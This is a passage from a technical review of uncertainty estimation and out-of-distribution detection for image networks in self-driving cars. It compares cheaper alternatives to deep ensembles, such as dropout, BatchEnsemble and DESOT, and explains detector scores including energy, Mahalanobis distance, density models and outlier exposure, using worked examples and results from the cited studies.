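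*UfM* (Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze, 2026) measured these costs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small Nvidia computer for robots. A network that estimates the distance to every point in a picture needed 27 milliseconds per picture and 138 megabytes of memory. Expanding it to an ensemble of ten added 252 milliseconds and 1,245 megabytes, bringing the time to 279 milliseconds, nearly three times what the camera allows. Even with FastDepth, a much lighter network, an ensemble of ten took 124 milliseconds.

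Even an ensemble of two networks can be too slow or too large for a microcontroller. In *QUTE* (2024), such an ensemble took about twice as long to run as one network, because these chips can't run networks in parallel. It also didn't fit into the 256 kilobytes of program memory on the smaller of the two chips tested.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which keeps the network from fitting the training data too closely. Engineers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on:

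1. Run the picture through the network with a random selection of units switched off.
2. Repeat this several times, with a new random selection each time.
3. Average the predictions and measure their disagreement, as with an ensemble.

Using dropout during operation requires only one training run and one set of weights. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that engineers can add it to an existing network by turning dropout back on. But it doesn't reduce the number of passes. In Sudhakar and colleagues' test, ten dropout passes used 1,854 millijoules of energy per picture, and an ensemble of ten used 1,857.

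The uncertainty estimates are usually worse too, since all the variants come from one trained network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compares four dropout passes with four separate networks. On the most heavily distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, dropout reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from the single network's 0.323 to 0.251, while the ensemble reduced it to 0.206. Dropout was no better than the single network at telling CIFAR-10 pictures from pictures of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.89. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), replacing dropout with an ensemble raised the correlation between an uncertainty-weighted error measure and driving performance from 0.69 to 0.80.

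*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) reports the opposite result for networks that predict the outcome of simulated crashes. An ensemble of ten predicted more accurately but, judging by how often its intervals contained the true value, understated the uncertainty by more than a factor of two. Dropout's intervals achieved full coverage with a tenth of the training compute. Very wide intervals would also achieve full coverage, so this doesn't prove that dropout was well calibrated. But the ensemble's understated uncertainty fits the earlier evidence on shared errors.

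### Snapshot ensembles

A snapshot ensemble collects its members during a single training run. The training program gradually reduces the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, until the network settles near a local minimum of the loss. The program then saves the weights, raises the learning rate sharply to move the network away from that minimum, and repeats the cycle. Thuy and Benoit cite a recommendation of four to eight snapshots.

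Training an ensemble of snapshots takes as little computation as training one network, but the car still has to store and run every snapshot. Early snapshots add variety to the ensemble but are less accurate than the later ones, which resemble each other.

### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives its members one shared table of weights and a few adjustments of their own. In a layer with weights $W$, member $i$ uses

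$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^\top)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the tables entry by entry, $s_i$ has one number for each input of the layer and $r_i$ has one for each output. For example, let the shared weights be 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. If a member has $r = (1, -1)$ and $s = (1, 2)$, its own weights are 1 and 4 in the top row and −3 and −8 in the bottom row.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and each member adds only 2,000 numbers, so eight members need about 1.02 million numbers instead of 8 million. The computer scales the inputs by $s_i$, applies the shared weights and scales the outputs by $r_i$, so it never has to build a separate weight table for each member. It can do this for all members at once by processing several copies of the picture together.

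Processing the copies together saves time only if the hardware has spare capacity, because the amount of arithmetic hardly changes. *Torch-Uncertainty* lists the same number of operations for BatchEnsemble as for a deep ensemble, about four times as many as for one network. On the Jetson, BatchEnsemble used only 15 percent less energy than the deep ensemble, 1,580 millijoules per picture instead of 1,857.

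### Several answers from one network

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several pictures at once and has a separate output layer for each. In training, the pictures are unrelated, and each output layer learns to classify its own picture. This forces the network to develop separate subnetworks inside one set of weights. In operation, the computer feeds the same picture into every input and treats the outputs as the predictions of an ensemble.

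Only the input and output layers grow, so a MIMO network needs little more computation than an ordinary one. The method relies on the network having spare capacity, and Thuy and Benoit cite evidence that engineers can remove 70 to 80 percent of a network's connections without making its predictions worse. With too many members, each subnetwork becomes too small to be accurate, so three or four members usually work best.

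*GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, 2026) gets several answers from an object detector in a related way. The type of detector it uses encodes the picture, then searches the encoding for objects with a group of learned queries. GroupEnsemble adds more groups and blocks any exchange between them, so each produces its own full set of boxes in the same pass. The spread of overlapping boxes indicates how uncertain an object's position and size are, which the confidence score doesn't show. The method performed about as well as dropout, and the two combined beat deep ensembles on some measures while using much less computation.

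### A comparison on industrial parts

Thuy and Benoit compared these ensembles using computer-generated pictures of industrial parts. They trained small networks on five kinds of part, then tested them on 1,500 new pictures of those parts and 3,000 pictures of ten unknown parts. The table gives computing requirements relative to a single network. The uncertainty column shows the most common total uncertainty on the unknown parts, out of a maximum of 2.32 bits.

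| Method | Accuracy on known parts | Uncertainty on unknown parts (bits) | Training time | Running time | Weights stored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 97.72% | about 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, 8 members | 98.53% | 0.95 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Snapshot ensemble, 8 members | 97.15% | 0.75 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble, 8 members | 98.65% | 1.0 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
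| MIMO, 3 members | 96.63% | 0.85 | 1.5 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

BatchEnsemble matched the deep ensemble on accuracy and uncertainty. In both methods, the uncertainty on unknown parts came largely from disagreement between members. In the snapshot and MIMO ensembles, it came mostly from uncertainty in each member's predictions, and these two ensembles were less accurate than a single network.

Thuy and Benoit also mixed the known and unknown parts and rejected the most uncertain predictions. Without rejection, about two thirds of the answers would be wrong, because the networks have no correct label for an unknown part. With a strict threshold, 45 percent of the single network's accepted answers were right, compared with 65 percent for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble did better than the deep ensemble at every threshold. Reducing either ensemble from eight members to four hardly affected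 accuracy on known parts, but at strict thresholds it lowered the share of accepted answers that were right by 5 to 8 points.

### Conflicting results for BatchEnsemble

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* finds almost none of this benefit in a larger network, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble with four members was right 93.8 percent of the time, compared with 94.1 percent for a single network and 95.2 percent for a deep ensemble. On pictures of house numbers, its members' average disagreement was 0.010, compared with 0.277 for the deep ensemble. BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, not much less than the deep ensemble's 75, because every member had to train on every picture.

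The CIFAR-10 study attributes Wen and colleagues' better results largely to their bigger networks and longer training. Size can't explain Thuy and Benoit's results, since their network had only about 81,000 weights. The starting values may matter more. Thuy and Benoit started the members' scaling factors as random plus and minus signs, a method that Wen and colleagues found often makes members more diverse. The CIFAR-10 study drew them from a bell curve centred on one, so its members began more alike. It also trained for 75 passes through the data, compared with Thuy and Benoit's 300. Neither study tested whether these choices account for the difference.

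*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) found that BatchEnsemble matched deep ensembles overall on tabular data and time series. But the two methods differed in one test, which removed extreme values from the California data set before training and added them to the test data. Their prediction errors were similar, but disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble and from 0.001 to 0.386 in the deep ensemble. An alarm threshold set for one method could therefore fail badly with the other.

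### Distillation

Distillation trains one network to imitate an ensemble. Engineers train the full ensemble, record its predictions on a set of pictures, and then train the single network to reproduce them. If that network learns only the averaged probabilities, it can't distinguish a picture that is ambiguous from one that the ensemble's members disagree about. Some versions therefore also train it to predict the ensemble's variance.

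The car then needs only one set of weights and one pass, but training takes more computation than training the ensemble alone. The new network also learns how the ensemble's members disagree only from the pictures used for distillation. If they agreed on nearly all of those pictures, the new network has few examples of what should raise its uncertainty, and it may not react to a tiger as the ensemble would have.

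### Keeping distances between inputs

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) and DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) each use a single network and measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. This fails if the network gives familiar and unfamiliar images the same features, a problem Pearce and colleagues call feature overlap.

Both methods use residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, and limit how strongly the correction can react to changes in the input. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times the distance between two inputs, with $c$ below one, then

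$$(1 - c)\,\|x - x'\| \;\leq\; \|(x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\| \;\leq\; (1 + c)\,\|x - x'\|$$

so the layer can't map two different inputs to the same point. The guarantee weakens with depth. With $c = 0.5$, ten layers could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DDU keeps the ordinary classifier and fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. It treats an image as unfamiliar if its features are improbable under every class's distribution.

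These methods need only one pass, but adding the limits to an existing network requires retraining it. They also measure unfamiliarity instead of disagreement, so they can't show that the training data allowed several answers. Sudhakar and colleagues consider single-pass methods in general less robust than ensembles when the data shift, while Gillis and Trappenberg view them more favourably.

### One member per frame

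A car's camera usually sees the same object in many successive pictures. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, use this to spread an ensemble over time. Their method, Deep Ensembles Spread Over Time (DESOT), runs one member on the first picture of an object, another on the next, and so on in rotation. It then averages the predictions along the object's track:

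$$p_{\text{DESOT}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_{\sigma(t)}(x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is picture $t$ of $T$, and $\sigma(t)$ is the member that runs on it.

The test used about 30,000 tracks of European traffic signs, each 11 pictures long. DESOT with five members was right 97.60 percent of the time, compared with 97.64 percent for running all five networks on every picture. A single network averaged over the track reached 97.34 percent, and a single network given only one picture reached 94.85 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came from using more pictures. Extra networks helped more on rare signs, where DESOT reached 89.5 percent and the single network 87.7 percent.

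Meding and colleagues also used entropy to detect signs outside the known classes. DESOT and the full ensemble both separated known from unknown signs with 91.9 percent accuracy, while the single network reached 89.5 percent. Temperature scaling raised the single network's accuracy to 91.6 percent, which removed most of the ensembles' advantage.

DESOT still requires training and storing every ensemble member, and it doesn't work on isolated pictures. When an object first appears, only one member has processed it, so disagreement can't be measured yet. At ten pictures a second, the fifth member runs 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car travelling at 15 metres per second has moved 6 metres by then. The method also depends on tracking, and if the tracker confuses two objects, DESOT averages predictions about different things. Even on a correct track, predictions may differ because the view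 has changed rather than because the networks disagree.

### Comparing views on a robot's computer

Sudhakar and colleagues treat differences between views as a source of information about uncertainty. Their method works with a single network that estimates distances:

1. Run the network on the new picture.
2. Group the estimated points into blobs in three-dimensional space, a few hundred for a whole room.
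3. Use the camera's known movement to work out which earlier blobs should appear in the same part of the picture.
4. Measure how far apart the matching blobs are in space. If the estimates were consistent, they would coincide.
5. Assign this disagreement to the nearby pixels and add the variance that the network itself predicts.

The method was tested on 100 video sequences of rooms from a data set not used in training. Its expected calibration error (ECE), based on how often the true distance was within 25 percent of the estimate, was 0.13, compared with 0.17 for an ensemble of ten, although the margins of error overlap slightly. It added 25 milliseconds per picture, compared with 252 for the ensemble, and used about 3 percent as much energy.

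The method assumes that nothing in the scene moves, which is a serious limitation on a road, where a walking pedestrian would create disagreement even if every distance estimate were correct. It also misses errors that stay the same from every angle. *TCUQ* (2025) uses consistency over time to estimate uncertainty on microcontrollers and reports 22 percent lower latency than a deep ensemble on the larger of two chips. The deep ensemble for CIFAR-10 didn't fit on the smaller chip.

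### Cost and quality compared

The table compares each substitute with the full ensemble in the same study. For the quality figures, lower is better, but figures for different measures or tasks aren't comparable. NLL is the negative log-likelihood. Sudhakar and colleagues' single network predicts its own variance.

| Substitute | Source | Cost relative to the full ensemble | Quality measure | Single network | Substitute | Full ensemble |
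| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout, 4 passes | *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | 24% of training time, 25% of weights, same number of passes | ECE, distorted CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | Sudhakar and colleagues | Same energy | NLL, distances | 4.10 | 3.87 | 1.33 |
| Snapshot, 8 members | Thuy and Benoit | 13% of training time, same running time and weights | NLL, known parts | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.044 |
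| BatchEnsemble, 8 members | Thuy and Benoit | 23% of training time, 19% of running time, 14% of weights | NLL, known parts | 0.105 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| BatchEnsemble, 4 members | *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* | 81% of training time, 25% of weights | ECE, distorted CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.206 |
| BatchEnsemble, 10 members | Sudhakar and colleagues | 85% of energy | NLL, distances | 4.10 | 2.15 | 1.33 |
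| MIMO, 3 members | Thuy and Benoit | 19% of training time, 14% of running time | NLL, known parts | 0.105 | 0.106 | 0.044 |
| DESOT, 5 members | Meding and colleagues | 20% of passes, same training and storage | ECE, traffic signs | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| One network, compared across views | Sudhakar and colleagues | 3% of energy | NLL, distances | 4.10 | 1.11 | 1.33 |

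## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

Most OOD detectors compute their score with one trained network, so they need much less computation than an ensemble, and many work with an existing network without retraining it. Depending on the detector, the score is based on the network's outputs, its inner features or the picture itself. Other methods add unfamiliar pictures to the training data.

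In the formulas below, a higher score always means a more suspicious picture, although some of the original papers use the opposite sign.

### Scores from the network's outputs

The simplest score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016, is the softmax score with its sign reversed:

$$S_{\text{softmax}}(x) = -\max_i p_i$$

It can't distinguish logits of 2, 1 and 0 from logits of 102, 101 and 100, and gives both −0.665.

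ODIN, from 2017, changes this score in two ways. It divides the logits by a very high temperature, such as 1,000, and it shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the softmax score. The shift tends to raise the score more for familiar pictures than for unfamiliar ones, which moves the two groups apart. At a high temperature $T$ with $K$ classes, the largest probability is approximately

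$$\max_i p_i \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{z_{\max} - \bar{z}}{T}\right)$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The score therefore ranks pictures by how far the top logit is above the average. Logits of 4, 4 and −5 have an ordinary softmax score of only 0.50, because two classes tie, while logits of 4, 2 and 0 score 0.87. At a high temperature the order reverses, since the gaps to the average are 3 and 2. This is useful when a picture clearly shows something familiar but fits two classes equally well. But the gap is still 1 for both 2, 1, 0 and 102, 101, 100.

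*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes how researchers traced ODIN's success to this move from probabilities back towards logits, and then began to use the logits directly. The maximum logit score is

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_i z_i$$

which is −2 for the weaker response and −102 for the stronger one.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits:

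$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i / T}$$

With a temperature of 1, the sum of exponentials for logits 2, 1 and 0 is 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, and its natural logarithm is 2.41. For logits 102, 101 and 100, the logarithm is 102.41. The energies are therefore −2.41 and −102.41. The first input has the higher energy, so the detector rates it as much more likely to be out-of-distribution.

Liu and colleagues also show why softmax loses this difference. At a temperature of 1,

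$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i z_i$$

The log of the softmax score, which equals the energy plus the largest logit, is −2.41 + 2 = −0.41 for the weaker response and −102.41 + 102 = −0.41 for the stronger one. A stronger response lowers the energy and raises the largest logit, and the two changes cancel. In one real example, a CIFAR-10 picture and a house number had softmax scores of 1.00 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

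Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of familiar pictures, so energy reflects how common a picture is in the training data. The argument is incomplete because the training loss, the negative log-likelihood, depends only on differences between logits. Adding 100 to every logit for a picture lowers its energy by 100 but leaves the loss unchanged. Energy is useful because trained networks usually produce larger logits for familiar pictures, though the loss doesn't guarantee this.

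"Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection" tested the energy score with a network trained on CIFAR-10 and six sets of unfamiliar pictures. The average FPR95 fell from 51.0 percent with the softmax score to 33.0 percent with energy, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9 to 91.9 percent. For pictures of textures, FPR95, which is measured at one threshold, improved from 59.3 to 52.8 percent, but AUROC, which covers the full range of thresholds, fell from 88.5 to 85.2 percent.

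Energy and the maximum logit also fail on the magnified inputs in Hein and colleagues' theorem. If magnification turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into 10, 5 and 0, the energy falls from −2.41 to −10.01, which makes the input look more familiar.

Detectors can also fail on real pictures. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. For the softmax score, maximum logit, energy and entropy, the average FPR95 was above 60 percent, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar pictures. On pictures of striped textures, these scores did about as well as guessing. They are also vulnerable to feature overlap because they depend on the final features.

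### Distances between features

A detector can instead compare a picture's final features with those of the training pictures. The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2018, measures the distance to the nearest class average:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

Here $h$ is the picture's list of features and $\mu_c$ is the average list for class $c$. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how much each feature varies within a class and which features vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures vary little.

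Suppose a network has two features and two classes. The class averages are (0, 0) for cars and (8, 0) for pedestrians. Within each class, the first feature has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the features are uncorrelated. The table compares two new pictures.

| Features | Ordinary distance to the car average | Squared Mahalanobis distance to cars | Squared Mahalanobis distance to pedestrians | Score |
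| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3²/4 = 2.25 | 5²/4 = 6.25 | 2.25 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2²/0.25 = 16 | 8²/4 + 2²/0.25 = 32 | 16 |

The picture at (0, 2) is closer to the car average in ordinary distance, but its score is seven times as high because the second feature is rarely that far from its average in the training data.

Mahalanobis distance also depends on the covariance between features. If two features each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.8, they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from an average of (0, 0) in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.11 and 10, because the second point has an unusual combination of values.

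This approach assumes that unfamiliar pictures have unusual features. Li and colleagues trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely above guessing. They also trained linear classifiers on features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, though a real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar ones to train on. Even these classifiers couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder data sets.

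Even when the features distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, the distance may give too much weight to irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar pictures to select the most useful directions in the feature space, which raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar data set made detection worse on others, so engineers can't choose the best directions without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input will appear.

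The covariance correction can also make detection worse. With features from an ImageNet network, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariances with the identity matrix, which turns the Mahalanobis distance into Euclidean distance. Detection improved at every step, even though the modified covariances described the in-distribution features less and less accurately.

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need class averages or a covariance matrix. It stores the training features and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest one:

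$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \| h - h_{(k)} \|$$

If cars by day and cars by night form two separate clusters, their average lies in the empty space between them. The Mahalanobis score would treat a picture whose features fall there as ordinary, whereas the nearest-neighbour score would be high. The drawback of the nearest-neighbour score is the storage and search time it needs. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 final features, so storing them for all 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The score also fails when features overlap, since a dog with the features of a cat has many close neighbours.

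In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) search for an input's neighbours at every layer and compare their labels with the predicted class. Many mismatches mean that the training data give the prediction little support. The method compares the number of mismatches with the numbers for a separate set of labelled pictures to get a score between 0 and 1, called credibility. If only 5 percent of those pictures had at least as many mismatches, the credibility is 0.05. For transformed pictures and classes missing from training, average credibility was below 10 percent, while the ordinary network's confidence was between 20 and 50 percent. Searching every layer takes more computation than searching only the last one, but the neighbours help an engineer explain a prediction.

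### Unusually large or unusually combined features

An unfamiliar picture sometimes activates a few units far more strongly than training pictures do, which can inflate the logits. ReAct, from 2021, caps every final feature at a limit $c$ before computing the logits:

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Engineers set ReAct's cap on feature values near the upper end of the values that occur on training pictures, and they usually compute the energy from the resulting logits. Suppose a class gives each of three features a weight of 1. A familiar picture with features 1.5, 1.2 and 1.8 has a logit of 4.5. An unfamiliar one with features 1, 0.8 and 9 has a logit of 10.8, so it looks more familiar. A cap of 2 lowers the unfamiliar picture's logit to 3.8 and leaves the familiar one's at 4.5. ReAct can't help if an unfamiliar picture reaches a high logit through ordinary feature values.

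Virtual-logit matching (ViM), from 2022, looks for feature combinations that rarely occur in training. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and measures the part of a new picture's features that these directions can't account for. Let $r$ be the length of that part. ViM turns it into a logit for an imaginary extra class:

$$z_0 = \alpha r, \qquad S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \frac{e^{z_0}}{e^{z_0} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}$$

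The constant $\alpha$ scales the virtual logit $z_0$ so that, on training pictures, its average equals that of the largest ordinary logit. If the ordinary logits are 2, 1 and 0, a virtual logit of 0.5 gives a score of 0.13, and a virtual logit of 3 gives 0.64. Rashid and colleagues also add a class for unfamiliar inputs, but ViM doesn't require retraining.

ViM combines features and logits because each may detect unfamiliar inputs that the other misses. Li and colleagues tested ViM and a simpler method that puts the Mahalanobis and softmax scores on the same scale and adds them. With some networks, the sum was better at identifying textures as unfamiliar, but it had no clear advantage on two other data sets, and ViM didn't consistently beat the separate scores. Combining features and logits also can't overcome feature overlap, which affects both.

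Box monitors use a simpler rule. They record the lowest and highest value that each unit reached on training pictures and raise an alarm when a new value falls outside its range. With several boxes, one for each group of similar training features, the monitor accepts a picture if it fits inside any of them:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if, for some box } j, \quad l_{ij} \leq h_i \leq u_{ij} \text{ for every unit } i$$

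In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor for a network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing. They recorded the network's logits only for correct detections, so its mistakes in training wouldn't widen the boxes.

Checking ranges is fast and easy to explain, but one extreme training picture can stretch a box, and the ranges don't record which values occur together. In the earlier example with correlated features, a box from −2 to 2 on both features would accept (1, −1), although the Mahalanobis distance shows that this combination is unusual. Using more, smaller boxes reduces this problem but also rejects more ordinary pictures.

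### Density models

Another approach ignores the classifier and models the pictures themselves. A density model learns which pictures are common in the training set and gives each new one a density, or likelihood, $p(x)$. The OOD score is

$$S_{\text{density}}(x) = -\log p(x)$$

so a picture with a low density is suspicious.

This method failed badly when Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.464, while pictures of house numbers, which the model had never been trained on, averaged 2.389. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per picture. The model therefore gave a typical house number a density about $2^{3300}$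 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture.

A model trained on clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a model trained on house numbers didn't give higher densities to CIFAR-10 pictures. Two other kinds of density model had the same problem, and averaging five Glow models made almost no difference.

Glow turns a picture $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$ through a reversible transformation. Its density has two parts:

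$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

The first term measures how common the transformed numbers are under a bell-shaped distribution, and the second measures how much the transformation stretches the space around the picture. The first term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, which suggested that the stretching was at fault. But house numbers still had higher densities when Nalisnick and colleagues built a version that stretches the space equally for every picture.

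Their explanation is that the two data sets have similar average colours, but house numbers vary less around them. A one-dimensional model shows the effect. If a bell curve has a variance of $\sigma^2$ and both data sets have the same average as the curve, the expected difference in log density is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unfamiliar}}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}[\log p] = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{familiar}} - \sigma^2_{\text{unfamiliar}}}{2\sigma^2}$$

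Data with less variation lie closer to the peak and get a higher density. For the equal-stretching version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derive a similar approximation from the variances in the three colour channels:

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_\psi^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

where $\sigma_\psi^2$ is the variance of the model's bell-shaped distribution and the $\alpha$ terms depend on its weights. The result can't be negative whatever the weights are, which would explain why longer training and ensembles didn't help. The derivation is only approximate and doesn't cover models that stretch some pictures more than others, but it made a prediction that they could test. When they moved the pixels of ordinary pictures closer to mid-grey, the densities rose. Pictures of a single constant colour had the highest densities of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

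Fog also reduces contrast and moves colours towards grey, so a density model on a car could rate a foggy street as more familiar than a clear one. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test this.

A high density also doesn't mean that a picture is typical. In a bell curve with thousands of dimensions, the density is highest at the centre, but almost no samples fall there because the region near the centre has far less volume than the space further out.

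Li and colleagues add that a detector needs the density of unfamiliar data as well as that of familiar data. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0, unfamiliar ones follow a curve centred on 2, and both have a variance of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar curve, so a detector that uses only that curve can't tell them apart. But the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar density is about 0.0025 at −2 and 7.4 at 2, so only the input at 2 is likely to be unfamiliar. Better density models don't necessarily solve this. When Li and colleagues trained models of different sizes on faces, those that fitted faces better weren't consistently better at recognising CIFAR-10 pictures as unfamiliar.

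### Reconstruction errors and simple image statistics

An autoencoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The difference between the original and the rebuilt picture $\hat{x}$ can serve as an OOD score:

$$S_{\text{rec}}(x) = \| x - \hat{x} \|^2$$

Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that scoring an input by its reconstruction error assumes both that the autoencoder rebuilds new pictures of familiar kinds well and that it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. Neither assumption always holds. A reconstruction that is perfect except for a shift of one pixel can have a large error, and an autoencoder that has learned general edges and surfaces might rebuild an unfamiliar animal, such as a tiger, quite accurately.

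Dario and colleagues use four simpler measurements: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which here measures how varied the pixel values are. They fit a curve to the values of each measurement in the training pictures and set limits that exclude the extremes, such as the most unusual 1 percent. The monitor flags a picture if any measurement is outside its limits. If each pair of limits excludes 1 percent of ordinary pictures, the four together flag between 1 and 4 percent of them, depending on how often the same picture is extreme on more than one measurement.

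These measurements respond to covariate shift. For example, Hodge and colleagues describe how night pictures differ in brightness and contrast from the daytime pictures a camera network learned from. An engineer can also see at once why the alarm went off. But the monitor can miss an unfamiliar object, such as a tiger crossing a sunny street, because it hardly changes the brightness of the whole picture. The monitor also checks each measurement separately, so it accepts any combination of individually normal values, as a single box does.

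### Training with outliers

Outlier exposure gives the network unfamiliar pictures during training and penalises it for being confident about them. Li and colleagues write the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x, y) \sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification penalty, $D_{\text{in}}$ is the training data and $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers. The target $u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to the outliers. With three classes, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 on an outlier give a penalty of 2.03, while equal probabilities give the minimum, 1.10. The monitor can then use the ordinary softmax score during operation.

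Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to energy. Their additional loss is

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

Energy training penalises familiar pictures whose energy is above the limit $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. This directly trains the network to give the two groups different energies, which ordinary training does not. On the six test sets for CIFAR-10, average FPR95 was 33.0 percent for the energy score without outliers, 8.5 percent after outlier exposure and 3.3 percent after energy training. The outliers came from a very large and varied collection of small web pictures, so they probably covered many of the features in the test sets.

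The choice of outliers can decide whether the method works. The network that Hein and colleagues trained on noise was still confident about many real pictures of unknown classes. Li and colleagues give a clearer example using a different approach, in which the network learns an additional class for unfamiliar objects. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the additional class. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

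Outlier exposure can also make a network less robust. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers. On pictures of the same ten classes with covariate shift, the version trained with outliers was more than 10 percent less accurate across their tests. They suggest that it had learned to be uncertain about a wide range of pictures, including unusual pictures of things it should recognise. A car's network trained this way might be better at detecting that a tiger is unfamiliar but worse at recognising people in the rain.

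### How OpenOOD compares detectors

Published results are hard to compare because researchers test different networks and use different familiar and unfamiliar data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed the tests in more than 100 papers and found no consistent set-up. They built a common benchmark and used it to compare about 40 methods.

Each test combines pictures of the classes a classifier was trained on with two groups of out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures. Near-OOD pictures are harder to distinguish from the training classes than far-OOD pictures. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other objects and animals, from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far group contains digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures and 1,305 scenes because they showed classes that the network had been trained on.

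ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so it is difficult to say which other objects are similar to them. Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the unfamiliar data sets by how well detectors did on them. The near group consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-picked pictures. The far group has plants, textures and a varied set of everyday pictures. Low near-OOD results on ImageNet are therefore partly a consequence of how they formed the groups.

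Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as the cap in ReAct or the number of neighbours. Earlier researchers often chose these settings using the test pictures themselves, which made the results look too good. OpenOOD provides separate unfamiliar pictures for choosing settings, and these share no classes with the test pictures. It also keeps the test classes out of the pictures used for outlier exposure, because the first version of the benchmark had allowed some overlap.

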